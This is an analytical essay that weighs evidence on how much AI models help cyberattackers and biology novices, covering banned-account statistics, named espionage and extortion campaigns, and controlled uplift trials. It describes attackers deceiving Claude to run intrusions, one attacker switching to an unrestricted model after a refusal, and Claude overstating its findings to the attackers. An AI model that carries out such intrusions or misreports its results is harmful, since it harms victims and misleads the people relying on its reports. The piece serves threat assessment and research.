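Better detection is the obvious possible explanation, and Guru and colleagues accept that it may have contributed. Suppose, in another invented example, that 1,000 low-risk and 500 medium-risk attackers use a model in each half of the year. In the first half, the developer catches 20% of both groups, so it bans 200 low-risk and 100 medium-risk accounts, and a third of its sample is medium-risk. In the second half, it still catches 20% of the low-risk group but 50% of the medium-risk group. It therefore bans 200 low-risk and 250 medium-risk accounts, and the medium-risk share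 rises to 56%. The change in detection alone reproduces nearly the whole rise, without any attacker changing their behaviour.

Detection can also affect the score directly. Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals Anthropic uses to rate an actor, and the impact component includes classifier scores, so a more sensitive classifier could raise the score for the same conduct. Anthropic could test for this by rescoring the earlier accounts with its later classifiers. If the first-half share stayed near 33.5%, the case for a real change in behaviour would be much stronger.

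Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but the 832 accounts can't establish it. The size of the sample depends on how many attackers Anthropic caught and how much detail each left. The share of medium-risk accounts could also rise even if the total number of attackers fell.

### Does the attacker's skill still matter?

Guru and colleagues argue that technical skill is now a weak guide to how much a model helps an attacker. This finding would change the hospital's threat model most, since security teams usually take more precautions against skilled attackers, partly because unskilled ones seldom get far. The researchers removed the skill rating from the ARiES score and found a correlation of r = 0.28 between that rating and the rest of the score. Differences in skill therefore account statistically for about 8% (0.28²) of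 the variation in the remaining score.

The number of techniques an attacker uses is no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. It is also a weak indicator of skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least-skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most-skilled about 20.

Guru and colleagues add that removing skill from the score leaves the ranking of accounts almost unchanged. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because skill is only part of a component worth 35 of the 100 points, so removing it would probably have left most of the ranking intact anyway.

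Two months later, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) found that an attacker's skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. Unskilled attackers could put together malicious projects that technically worked but had trouble improving them, while skilled ones built complex and capable tools. The study used prompt logs, the records that AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on a user's own machine. Talos could read these logs because the attackers had accidentally exposed them online, as Axios reported in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

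The individual cases are more mixed than this summary. One person wanted to find out which of tens of millions of old email addresses still worked. Biasini rates them as intermediate to advanced at running bulk email, but novice to intermediate at software development. A model did most of the work of building and maintaining a platform for this task, and Biasini judges that it greatly extended what the person could do. But the platform remained faulty throughout the recorded period, Gmail began to restrict its messages, and much of the model's work was repairing problems that its own earlier changes had caused.

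Another attacker, also a novice-to-intermediate developer but a more experienced operator, used AI to build a system for stealing passwords and other credentials. The target list had 9,180 computers, and the recovered files held data from 54 victims, or 0.6%. A third person, whom Biasini places at junior to intermediate level in security work, had a model try about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. A fourth urged a model to find serious flaws but could not suggest where to look, and probably got little of value.

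### Two studies of different things

Guru and colleagues measured how concerning a case is, while Biasini judged how well the attacker's project worked. An attacker's skill can affect the second without being correlated with the first. Suppose 100 novices and 100 experts all ask a model to help them steal hospital records, and both groups average 50 on ARiES. If 5 novices and 40 experts succeed, skill has no correlation with the score but makes success eight times as likely.

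In NIST's terms, Guru and colleagues provide some evidence about accessibility (who can attempt an attack), while Biasini's evidence is about attainment (how many attempts succeed). The hospital's team could accept both and expect more attempts by people who would not have tried before, and expect many of those attempts to fail.

Each study's measure of skill also has problems. In Anthropic's study, Claude grades the actor's skill from their prompts and use of tools. Claude may underrate an expert who hands everything over to the model, because they leave few signs of expertise, and overrate a beginner who pastes in somebody else's instructions. Random errors like these push a correlation towards zero, so the true correlation could be stronger than 0.28.

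Biasini's ratings have a different weakness. The analysts inferred an attacker's skill partly from the quality of what the attacker built, so we should expect the attackers they rated as more skilled to have built better things. Talos also published only a few cases, which it chose to show the breadth of what it had found. We can use them to see how skill matters in particular operations, but not to estimate how much it matters on average.

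Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed a much larger sample of ordinary users, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each person's expertise in the task rather than in programming, so an accountant who had never used a programming language could count as an expert on an accounting task. Separate classifiers judged whether each session succeeded and whether there was hard evidence of success, such as software that passed its tests.

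Novice sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Occupation made much less difference, with verified success in about 30% of sessions for people in software jobs and about 26% for people in other jobs.

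This suggests that a model can partly replace the ability to write code, but is a poorer substitute for understanding the task. Biasini's bulk emailer, who knew the trade but couldn't have built the tools alone, fits this pattern. In Anthropic's data, too, most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, with little more for experts. If the same holds for crime, the attackers who gain most may be experienced fraudsters and extortionists who previously had to hire a programmer. A threat model would then need to sort attackers by how well they know the crime, and put less weight on whether they can code.

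Criminals may differ from ordinary users, though, because defenders are trying to stop them, and a program that passes its tests may still fail on a guarded network. Anthropic's measure may also be biased towards experts, who probably run tests and save their work more often, and so more often leave hard evidence when they succeed.

### Who is missing from the records

All these figures describe attackers whom somebody noticed. The 832 accounts were also limited to those with enough detail to map. An account that Anthropic bans after its second request leaves little to map, so the accounts in the sample probably belong to busier and more persistent people. The median of 16 techniques may therefore be well above what a typical misuser asks for.

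Detection also catches some attackers more often than others. If skilled attackers are better at hiding, the skilled ones in the data are disproportionately those who made mistakes or took unusual risks. Their results may be worse than those of the experts who weren't caught, which would make skill look less important than it is. Talos's logs don't rely on developers detecting attackers, but they include only attackers who carelessly exposed their own files, so they probably underrepresent careful professionals too.

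The 832 accounts also cover only one company's models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), and adds that sophisticated attackers may choose other developers or open-weight models to avoid monitoring. Talos recorded a similar case, in which an attacker whose model had refused a request switched to one without such restrictions. Anthropic's records would show an attacker like that making requests and then stopping, but not what the attacker did next.

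Mishcon de Reya nevertheless reads the study as evidence of meaningful uplift, saying that models let unsophisticated attackers work at the technical level of far more capable ones. Anthropic more cautiously calls its evidence "consistent with" AI making attackers more dangerous. That caution is right because every account in the study used Claude, so the study has no baseline for measuring uplift. Some of the people behind the 560 accounts that had help with malware would presumably have written or bought it anyway.

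Breach records are the nearest thing to an outside check. According to Verizon, phishing made up 44% of the break-in techniques that attackers used AI for. If this help were very effective, one might expect phishing to account for a growing share of breaches. Phishing was the way in for 16% of the breaches Verizon collected for November 2024 to October 2025, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations, though it can't rule out an increase in fraud against individuals.

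However, a flat share is weak evidence. If AI had doubled the number of breaches by every method, phishing would still account for 16% of the total.

The share of break-ins that exploited software flaws did grow, from 20% to 31%, and Mishcon de Reya treats this as support for its view. AI may have played a part. But Verizon also found that in 2025 the median organisation had to fix 16 flaws from the US government's list of actively exploited ones, up from 11 the year before, and the median time to fix them fully rose from 32 days to 43. More flaws left open for longer would make exploitation more common even if no attacker used a model.

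The next year of account data may be even harder to interpret. Anthropic has used the findings to update its classifiers, has begun blocking some prohibited requests as they arrive, and routes riskier security work through its Cyber Verification Program. Each change affects which accounts Anthropic catches and what they can do before a ban. A comparison with the first 832 accounts will mean little unless Anthropic also reports which of the new accounts its old detectors would have caught.

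## What attackers achieved with public models

Records of banned accounts mostly show what attackers asked for. The hospital also needs to know what they achieved, and the best public evidence comes from investigations of individual campaigns. Anthropic publishes some of its investigations and gives each group of attackers a number beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group".

### GTG-1002, the first largely automated campaign

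In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, GTG-1002, using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to spy on technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had misled Claude about the purpose of the work.

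People chose the targets and approved each move to a more serious stage. Claude looked for weaknesses, broke in, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

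The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, but Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of break-ins. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported at least 30 breached organisations. If a handful means five, a threat modeller who used CyberScoop's figure would overestimate the success rate sixfold.

Claude also made mistakes that the attackers had to catch. It often overstated its findings, and it sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic regards the need to check Claude's work as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

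Under NIST's formula for automation, if people do only the remaining 10–20% of the work, the same staff can attempt between 1/0.2 = 5 and 1/0.1 = 10 times as many attacks. This roughly agrees with Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who told CyberScoop that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. But the formula leaves out the work people did to build the software framework that passed tasks to Claude and tracked the results. Klein called building it the hardest part of the whole system. A group that attacks 300 targets can spread that work across all of them, but building a framework to attack a single target may save no labour.

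Outside experts questioned how much of this was due to AI. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, who thought existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient.

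The size of the uplift depends heavily on whether Mitrokotsa is right. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of human work by hand and 15 hours with the model. Each person can then do 6.7 times as much (100/15). If ordinary scripts would already have cut the work to 40 hours, the model multiplies output by only 2.7 (40/15). Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, told Live Science that the attacks themselves were trivial, but he thought critics who dismissed them for that reason had missed that a model had largely coordinated them, which was new.

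Other critics questioned the evidence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected similar complaints and reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. According to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, independent agencies had not confirmed the attribution to China, and the Chinese embassy called it "unfounded speculation". Anthropic also corrected its claim that the model made thousands of requests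 per second. The model made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model, and suspected they wanted the attention. If so, the case is a poor guide to how spies use AI when they want to stay hidden.

These objections weaken the estimate of uplift more than the account of who did what, because Klein himself stressed how much human work the campaign needed.

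### Which thresholds applied to the 2026 cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in its cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. It says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, and these may have worked. Fewer criminals may also have had access to Fable and Mythos, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

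Anthropic names the model families but not the versions, so outsiders can't look up how it had assessed each model and can only tell which policy was in force. Anthropic's policy has had no cyber threshold since February 2026, so "below threshold" can describe only the earliest of these cases.

Anthropic said that older models such as Claude Opus 4 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist dangerous biological work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). A model below that level can still be very useful for stealing data.

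### Three operations compared

The three operations below had different goals, but in each the model did much of the work inside or around the victims' networks.

| | GTG-20006 | GTG-10007 | GTG-50014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Operators whose methods and targets match Russian state espionage | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective |
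| Goal | Intelligence on Ukraine, European governments and military drones | Espionage and a private stock of unknown software flaws | Data for extortion and sale |
| People's part | Chose targets and refined the automated workflows | Developed the workflows, used their output and took part in some break-ins | Set general goals and made money from the stolen data |
| Model's part | Researched targets, ran phishing and parts of the break-ins, rebuilt malware and organised stolen data | Searched for flaws around the clock, scouted networks and collected documents | Made sense of unfamiliar systems, wrote and ran code, and repeated this until the task was complete |
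| Result | More than 20 organisations targeted; mail stolen from at least eight | About 50 organisations targeted; Anthropic describes three successful intrusions | Several large thefts, including data from about 200 customers of one software company |

Target counts can't be compared directly with victim counts. GTG-20006's target total includes organisations that it only scanned or that appeared only in its planning. GTG-10007 took student data from an education-technology company, reached a retailer's live systems and obtained citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency. If these were its only successes, it broke into about 6% of its targets. Its automated workflows covered the whole world, but its operators focused their hands-on work on victims in China.

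GTG-10007 also set up what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry, in which agents examined security products for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested the code on copies of the products in the group's own lab. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. Some may not have been real, since Claude had often overstated its findings for GTG-1002, but the operators did confirm several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

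The ShinyHunters affiliates worked fastest. They usually started with stolen credentials, which one operator collected by searching 1.8 million mobile apps. In one case, they went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they extracted more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and tried to extort a ransom. Anthropic doesn't say whether any victim paid.

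Some of this resembles the automation that OpenAI classes as High, but it doesn't establish that the Claude models involved would be rated High under OpenAI's tests. The operators' frameworks also contributed to the results, and we don't know how well protected most of the victims were.

Anthropic says several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step, so more automation didn't always mean more harm.

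### Uplift as speed, scale and depth

In its September report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it. It looks for changes in speed, scale and depth, and describes them in words without combining them into a score. Speed is roughly how quickly attackers work, and scale is how many targets and how much data they can handle. Depth seems to cover both how far they get into each target and how much specialist knowledge they can draw on.

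GTG-20006 is the easiest of the three operations to assess in this way because Microsoft (2026) investigated part of the same activity. Microsoft attributes the campaign to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The two companies cooperated, so their accounts aren't fully independent, but Microsoft could see parts of the operation that don't appear in Claude's records.

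The clearest gain in speed came from rebuilding malware. Spies traditionally use a tool until defenders learn to detect it, and then need time to make another. GTG-20006's agents tested its malware against security products and modified it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic doesn't say how long this took, and says only that attackers can now outpace defenders "at least in theory".

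Faster rebuilding helps a group most against defenders who detect its tools quickly, as an invented example shows. If defenders take ten days to detect a tool and the group takes five days to replace it, the group has a working tool for 10 days out of every 15, or 67% of the time. Cutting the replacement time to half a day raises this to 10 days out of 10.5, or 95%, so rebuilding ten times faster gives the group only 43% more working time. Against defenders who detect each tool within one day, the same improvement quadruples working time, from 17% to 67%. The gain would be smaller for a group that kept spare tools ready, as a state service probably does.

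The group extracted hundreds of gigabytes of data. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a North African government authority, and it compromised at least three suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests with links to Ukraine.

However, Russian hackers had worked at this scale before. Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026) describes a campaign by Forest Blizzard, a group in Russian military intelligence, that had intercepted internet traffic since at least August 2025. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the campaign affected more than 18,000 networks and that Microsoft had identified over 200 affected organisations. If Forest Blizzard did this without AI, which isn't certain, a Russian service could already spy on many organisations at once, and the model's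 main contribution to scale in GTG-20006 would be that fewer people could do the work.

The best example of depth is the group's analysis of a development kit for a drone's vision system, which it had stolen. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that the group spent several days using Claude to work out the design, parts, suppliers and details of an unannounced product. An intelligence service presumably has engineers who could do the same analysis, but a hacking team might have to wait for them. A criminal group would probably have had to hire somebody.

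The group could probably have run much of the campaign without a model. Microsoft says that AI supported a "significant portion" of the operations, but also that Midnight Blizzard had been using the same kind of phishing since August 2024 and that the phishing "does not appear fundamentally novel". Using this phishing on hotel Wi-Fi may have made the fake requests more convincing, but neither company credits AI with that idea. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), published after GTG-1002, made the more general point that state hackers had long had the advantage without AI. Without Claude, GTG-20006 would most likely have needed more staff, or pursued fewer targets at once and taken longer to replace its tools.

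We can't estimate the harm from these three measures alone. We would also need to know what Russia did with the stolen mail and drone designs, and whether it would have obtained them anyway.

### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

Anthropic's first conclusion from its cyber cases is that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". This combines two claims, that fewer people can run a large campaign and that less skilled people can run one.

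The evidence that models save attackers labour is strong. Anthropic reports single operators handling dozens of victims in parallel, more than anyone could manage manually. Cheaper labour also changes who is worth attacking. Suppose an attack on a small hospital costs $40,000 in labour and has a 5% chance of producing a $400,000 ransom. The expected income is $20,000, so a rational gang leaves the hospital alone. If a model cuts the labour cost to $10,000, the attack becomes profitable, even though neither the gang's skill nor the hospital's defences have changed.

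The evidence about skill is weaker. GTG-20006 appears to belong to an experienced state service, so it can't show what unskilled people can do. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) attributes GTG-10007's exploit foundry to two Chinese undergraduates, but they were studying computing and communications engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic also refers to multiple operators, some of whom may have been more experienced.

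The ShinyHunters affiliates support the claim better. Anthropic says such operators very often may not understand the systems they attack and leave the details to the model. But the affiliates did know which data victims would pay to keep private and where to sell the rest. They fit the pattern in Anthropic's data on ordinary users, for whom knowing the task mattered more than knowing how to code. A lone political hacker, GTG-50029, got into at least 14 of 42 targets. This is strong evidence about labour, but we would need to know what that person could do beforehand for it to be equally strong evidence about skill.

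GTG-1002 needed capable people to build its framework, but Anthropic says that anybody can now download software that reproduces much of it. Anthropic also concluded from the 832 banned accounts that orchestration, the ability to coordinate models and tools, now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers better than technical skill does. Orchestration is also a skill, but attackers can partly obtain it by downloading somebody else's work.

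"Sophisticated" also needs qualifying, because Anthropic says the attacks relied on familiar methods such as stolen credentials, phishing and unpatched devices, and none on an entirely novel technique. (GTG-10007's software flaws were new, but searching for such flaws is an old practice.) *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which reviews misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, similarly finds that attackers use models to speed up their work and rarely for novel attacks. It also identifies JadePuffer, a July 2026 operation, as the first documented ransomware attack carried out entirely by a model. (Ransomware locks victims' files until they pay.) For the hospital, this suggests that the usual defences still address the right weaknesses but may have to work faster and withstand more attempts.

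We can therefore accept that small groups now run campaigns that used to require large ones. It is less clear whether people with little relevant skill can do the same. To find out, researchers would need to know what the attackers could do before they had the model, and to study failed attempts as well as successful ones.

### What selected cases can't show about frequency

Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and calls them the most notable and novel activity it has identified. They can prove that something is possible, but not how common it is. If Anthropic published five major campaigns, the same five accounts could have come from 500 groups that tried, a success rate of 1%, or from 50,000, a success rate of 0.01%.

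Martin notes that Anthropic gave no broader figures on the scale of the misuse it detects. The very small share of banned accounts rated high or critical suggests that campaigns as serious as these are rare among the attackers Anthropic catches. But the data on those accounts cover a partly different period, and the ratings don't measure success, so the success rate remains unknown.

The cases can't establish a trend either. Anthropic disclosed one largely automated campaign in November 2025 and several in September 2026. The number of such campaigns may have grown, but the September report also covered a longer period, and Anthropic had improved its detection in the meantime.

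Selection can bias the estimate in both directions. Notable cases are more likely to be successful ones, so they make models look more useful to attackers than they typically are. But attackers missing from the banned accounts are also missing from these cases, and some of them may have achieved more. These two errors may not cancel out.

Anthropic also has mixed incentives. Dramatic cases can support its views on regulation, as LeCun alleged, but they also link its product to crime. David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google, pointed out that the public knows about the September cases only because Anthropic investigated and disclosed them. He warned that companies will stop publishing if nobody encourages or requires them to. According to Martin, security experts largely applauded the report, which included the indicators of compromise that critics had said were missing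 in 2025. Other companies can use the indicators to check individual cases, but not to identify cases Anthropic left out.

The hospital can still use a selected case to test its defences, because that doesn't require knowing how common such attacks are. If its staff review security alerts once a day, a three-hour attack that starts at a random time has about an 88% chance of finishing before the next review. If they review alerts every two hours, at least one review will always fall during the attack, although staff would still have to recognise it. Three hours was among the fastest times Anthropic reported, so this is a demanding test rather than a forecast of the typical attack.

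## Measuring uplift in biology

The attackers Anthropic caught all had a model, so we can only guess what they would have achieved without one. A controlled trial avoids this problem by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. Several of the most informative public trials are in biology, where developers particularly worry about models helping people with little expertise.

### How a trial measures uplift

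A trial's participants should resemble the people in the threat model. If the concern is a novice working alone, the participants should be novices, and the result will be weak evidence about trained scientists. The researchers then randomly assign who gets a model. Some participants will be cleverer or more patient than others, but random assignment tends to spread them evenly across the groups, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

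The comparison group usually has internet access but no AI, so uplift is measured against what people can do with a search engine. Both groups attempt the same harmless task, and the researchers decide in advance what counts as success. Ideally, the graders don't know which participants had a model, because graders who expect models to help may score those participants more generously.

Researchers often report uplift as a ratio. If 30 of 100 people succeed with a model and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the ratio is 1.5. Another 200 people would have produced slightly different counts, so the researchers also give a range of plausible ratios, usually a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. In this example the interval is about 0.9 to 2.5. It contains 1, which would mean no effect, so the researchers would report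 no significant difference. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 1.3 to 1.8, which would be strong evidence of uplift.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks. The tasks represented the skills someone would need to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, but nothing the participants made could cause disease. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions for doing the tasks, and could try each one as often as they liked.

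An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group with models and 76 to a group with only the internet. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the developers' safety classifiers. Classifiers may block some of these requests when a customer uses a public API, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without these safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial, but funders had no authority over its design. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

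Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of a core sequence of three of the tasks as their main outcome. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This result depends on just nine people. If one more person had succeeded with a model and one fewer without, the ratio would have been 1.23, and models would have appeared to help slightly instead of hindering slightly. If 66 in every 1,000 novices would succeed with only the internet, the interval runs from 16 to 172 successes per 1,000 with a model. The trial is therefore good evidence against very large uplift, but it is too imprecise to show whether models halve a novice's chances, double them or leave them unchanged.

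The trial's designers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, or about 14 and 31 people. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both pairs of figures imply that models slightly more than double the success rate. That increase is within the trial's interval, so the forecasters may have been right about the uplift, but they overestimated how often novices would succeed. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 2% to 13%, well below the predicted 27%.

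The small number of successes also made uplift hard to detect. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting uplift if models had doubled the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing), and a 73% chance if models had tripled them.

### What the unfinished work shows

After the trial, Hong and colleagues analysed all five tasks together, using a statistical model in which the results for each task help to estimate the others. They estimated that AI models raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability that the models help at all. The upper limit matches the one for the core sequence by coincidence. This analysis is weaker evidence than the registered outcome, because the researchers chose the method after they knew how few people had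 succeeded.

Hong and colleagues estimate that models make someone 1.32 times as likely to complete a three-task sequence. This is lower than the 2.7 obtained by cubing the single-task figure of 1.4, because models helped with some tasks more than others, and the people who can get through the hardest task are probably those who would have managed the easier ones unaided.

Models did seem to help people get further. In a task that involved growing cells, 53 people succeeded with models and 42 without, and those with models succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in the number of successes narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, but excluding the others weakens the random assignment, because people may have dropped out of the two groups for different reasons. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller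 steps, and 21 of them were completed by more people with models than without. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn this head start into success, or might get stuck at the same point as everyone else.

A smaller trial had already pointed in the same direction. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a three-day task to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. But if the model made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, chance would put at least three of those four in the o1 group 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck.

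Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should focus on how uplift happens instead of trying to reach statistical significance. In their preparatory sessions, another version of ChatGPT often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The problem seemed to go away when they switched to o1. A threat modeller who knew that novices were failing for this reason would expect a better model to help them, but one who knew only the number of failures would have no reason to expect that.

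### Larger gains on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Their 57 novices worked on computers ("in silico"), answering difficult biology questions or writing programs to solve biological problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest task. Models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. However, 17% accuracy is only 3.4 times 5%. The figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, which is how the researchers label the interval. At 5% accuracy the odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying this by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or 18% accuracy. The two kinds of ratio differ more on easier tasks. If half the novices succeeded without a model, odds 4.16 times as high would mean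 that 81% succeeded with one, which is only 1.6 times as many.

The uplift is large by either measure, although the study was less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Ten participants alternated between working with and without a model instead of being randomly assigned to one group. Some also found test questions online.

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed, but the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The novices often did worse than the models did alone. On one test of laboratory knowledge, models scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%. Uplift could grow if users learn to rely on models more sensibly, even if the models don't improve.

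The advantage disappeared in one long task, in which the novices with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the most important scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect that this removed the need to search for it. If so, much of a model's value may come from finding the right information, and a model would help an attacker less if they already had it. But the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result is only weak evidence.

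Developers have also run their own trials. Anthropic had novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon and reported 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues say these results contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 a stricter safety classification. They add that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticises studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing comparison groups and inconsistent methods. It still recommends the measure that Anthropic used, people's performance with a model divided by their performance without one. But a ratio based on scores for written plans isn't comparable with one based on how many people finish a laboratory task, because a plan that scores twice as well may still fail at the same step.

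Vaccaro and colleagues also propose treating an infinite ratio, which occurs when nobody succeeds without the model, as a sign that the model has created a new ability. In a small trial, this would raise many false alarms. If 6.6% of novices can do a task unaided, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, a comparison group of five will contain no successes 71% of the time. A single success in the group using the model would then make the ratio infinite.

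### Why written and physical tasks give different answers

Hong's and Zhang's participants used many of the same models, so the models are unlikely to explain the difference. A better explanation is what participants had to do with the answers. In a written test, they can submit the model's text, and Zhang and colleagues found such text in many responses. In a laboratory, they have to carry out the answer by hand and judge by eye whether the work is going well. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because some skills are easier to copy from a video than from text.

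Novices also have trouble recognising a wrong answer. In one of the laboratory tasks, which involved DNA, models often gave incorrect designs and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than those without, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. An expert might have caught the mistakes. Anthropic similarly found that, among ordinary users of Claude Code, people who understood the task got much more out of the model than people who didn't.

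A single hard step can also make uplift hard to detect in a trial. Suppose a task has an easy part, which 20% of novices complete without a model and 80% with one, and a hard part, which 5% complete either way. If success on one part is independent of success on the other, 1% of novices finish the task without a model and 4% with one. The model has quadrupled the success rate, but in a trial with 77 people per group, this would mean about one success without the model and three with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scoring the easy part separately would show the uplift clearly.

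Some participants may not have used the models well. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using models, but 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image to one. More practice may not be enough, however, because in the cell-growing task the heaviest users did no better than the lightest.

For a threat model, written tests are most useful for estimating how much a model helps with planning and finding information, while laboratory trials are most useful for estimating whether a novice can carry out the plan. Neither covers the whole route to an attack. Hong and colleagues, for example, supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project.

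### Testing against a threshold instead of zero

A result of "no significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a dangerous one. An early planning study by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference with 2023 models, but with only 15 teams, it could have missed a fairly large effect. Conversely, a study with enough participants can find a statistically significant gain that is too small to matter.

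Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, exclude trivial gains by setting a minimum size in advance. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They call uplift "material" only if it is statistically significant and at least 10% of the measurement scale. For example, if experts rate a plan's chance of success from 0% to 100%, the average rating must rise by at least 10 percentage points.

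This rule adds a minimum size to the usual test against zero, but it doesn't test whether the true gain exceeds that minimum. Vaccaro and colleagues come closer to this by recommending an equivalence test when a result isn't significant, which checks whether the plausible effects all lie within limits set in advance. Four invented results show how the approaches differ when the threshold is 10 points. In the last column, a result counts as above or below the threshold only if its whole interval is on that side.

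| Average gain | 95% interval | Different from zero? | Material under the rule of Gupta and colleagues? | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1 to 5 | Yes | No | Below |
| 12 points | 4 to 20 | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
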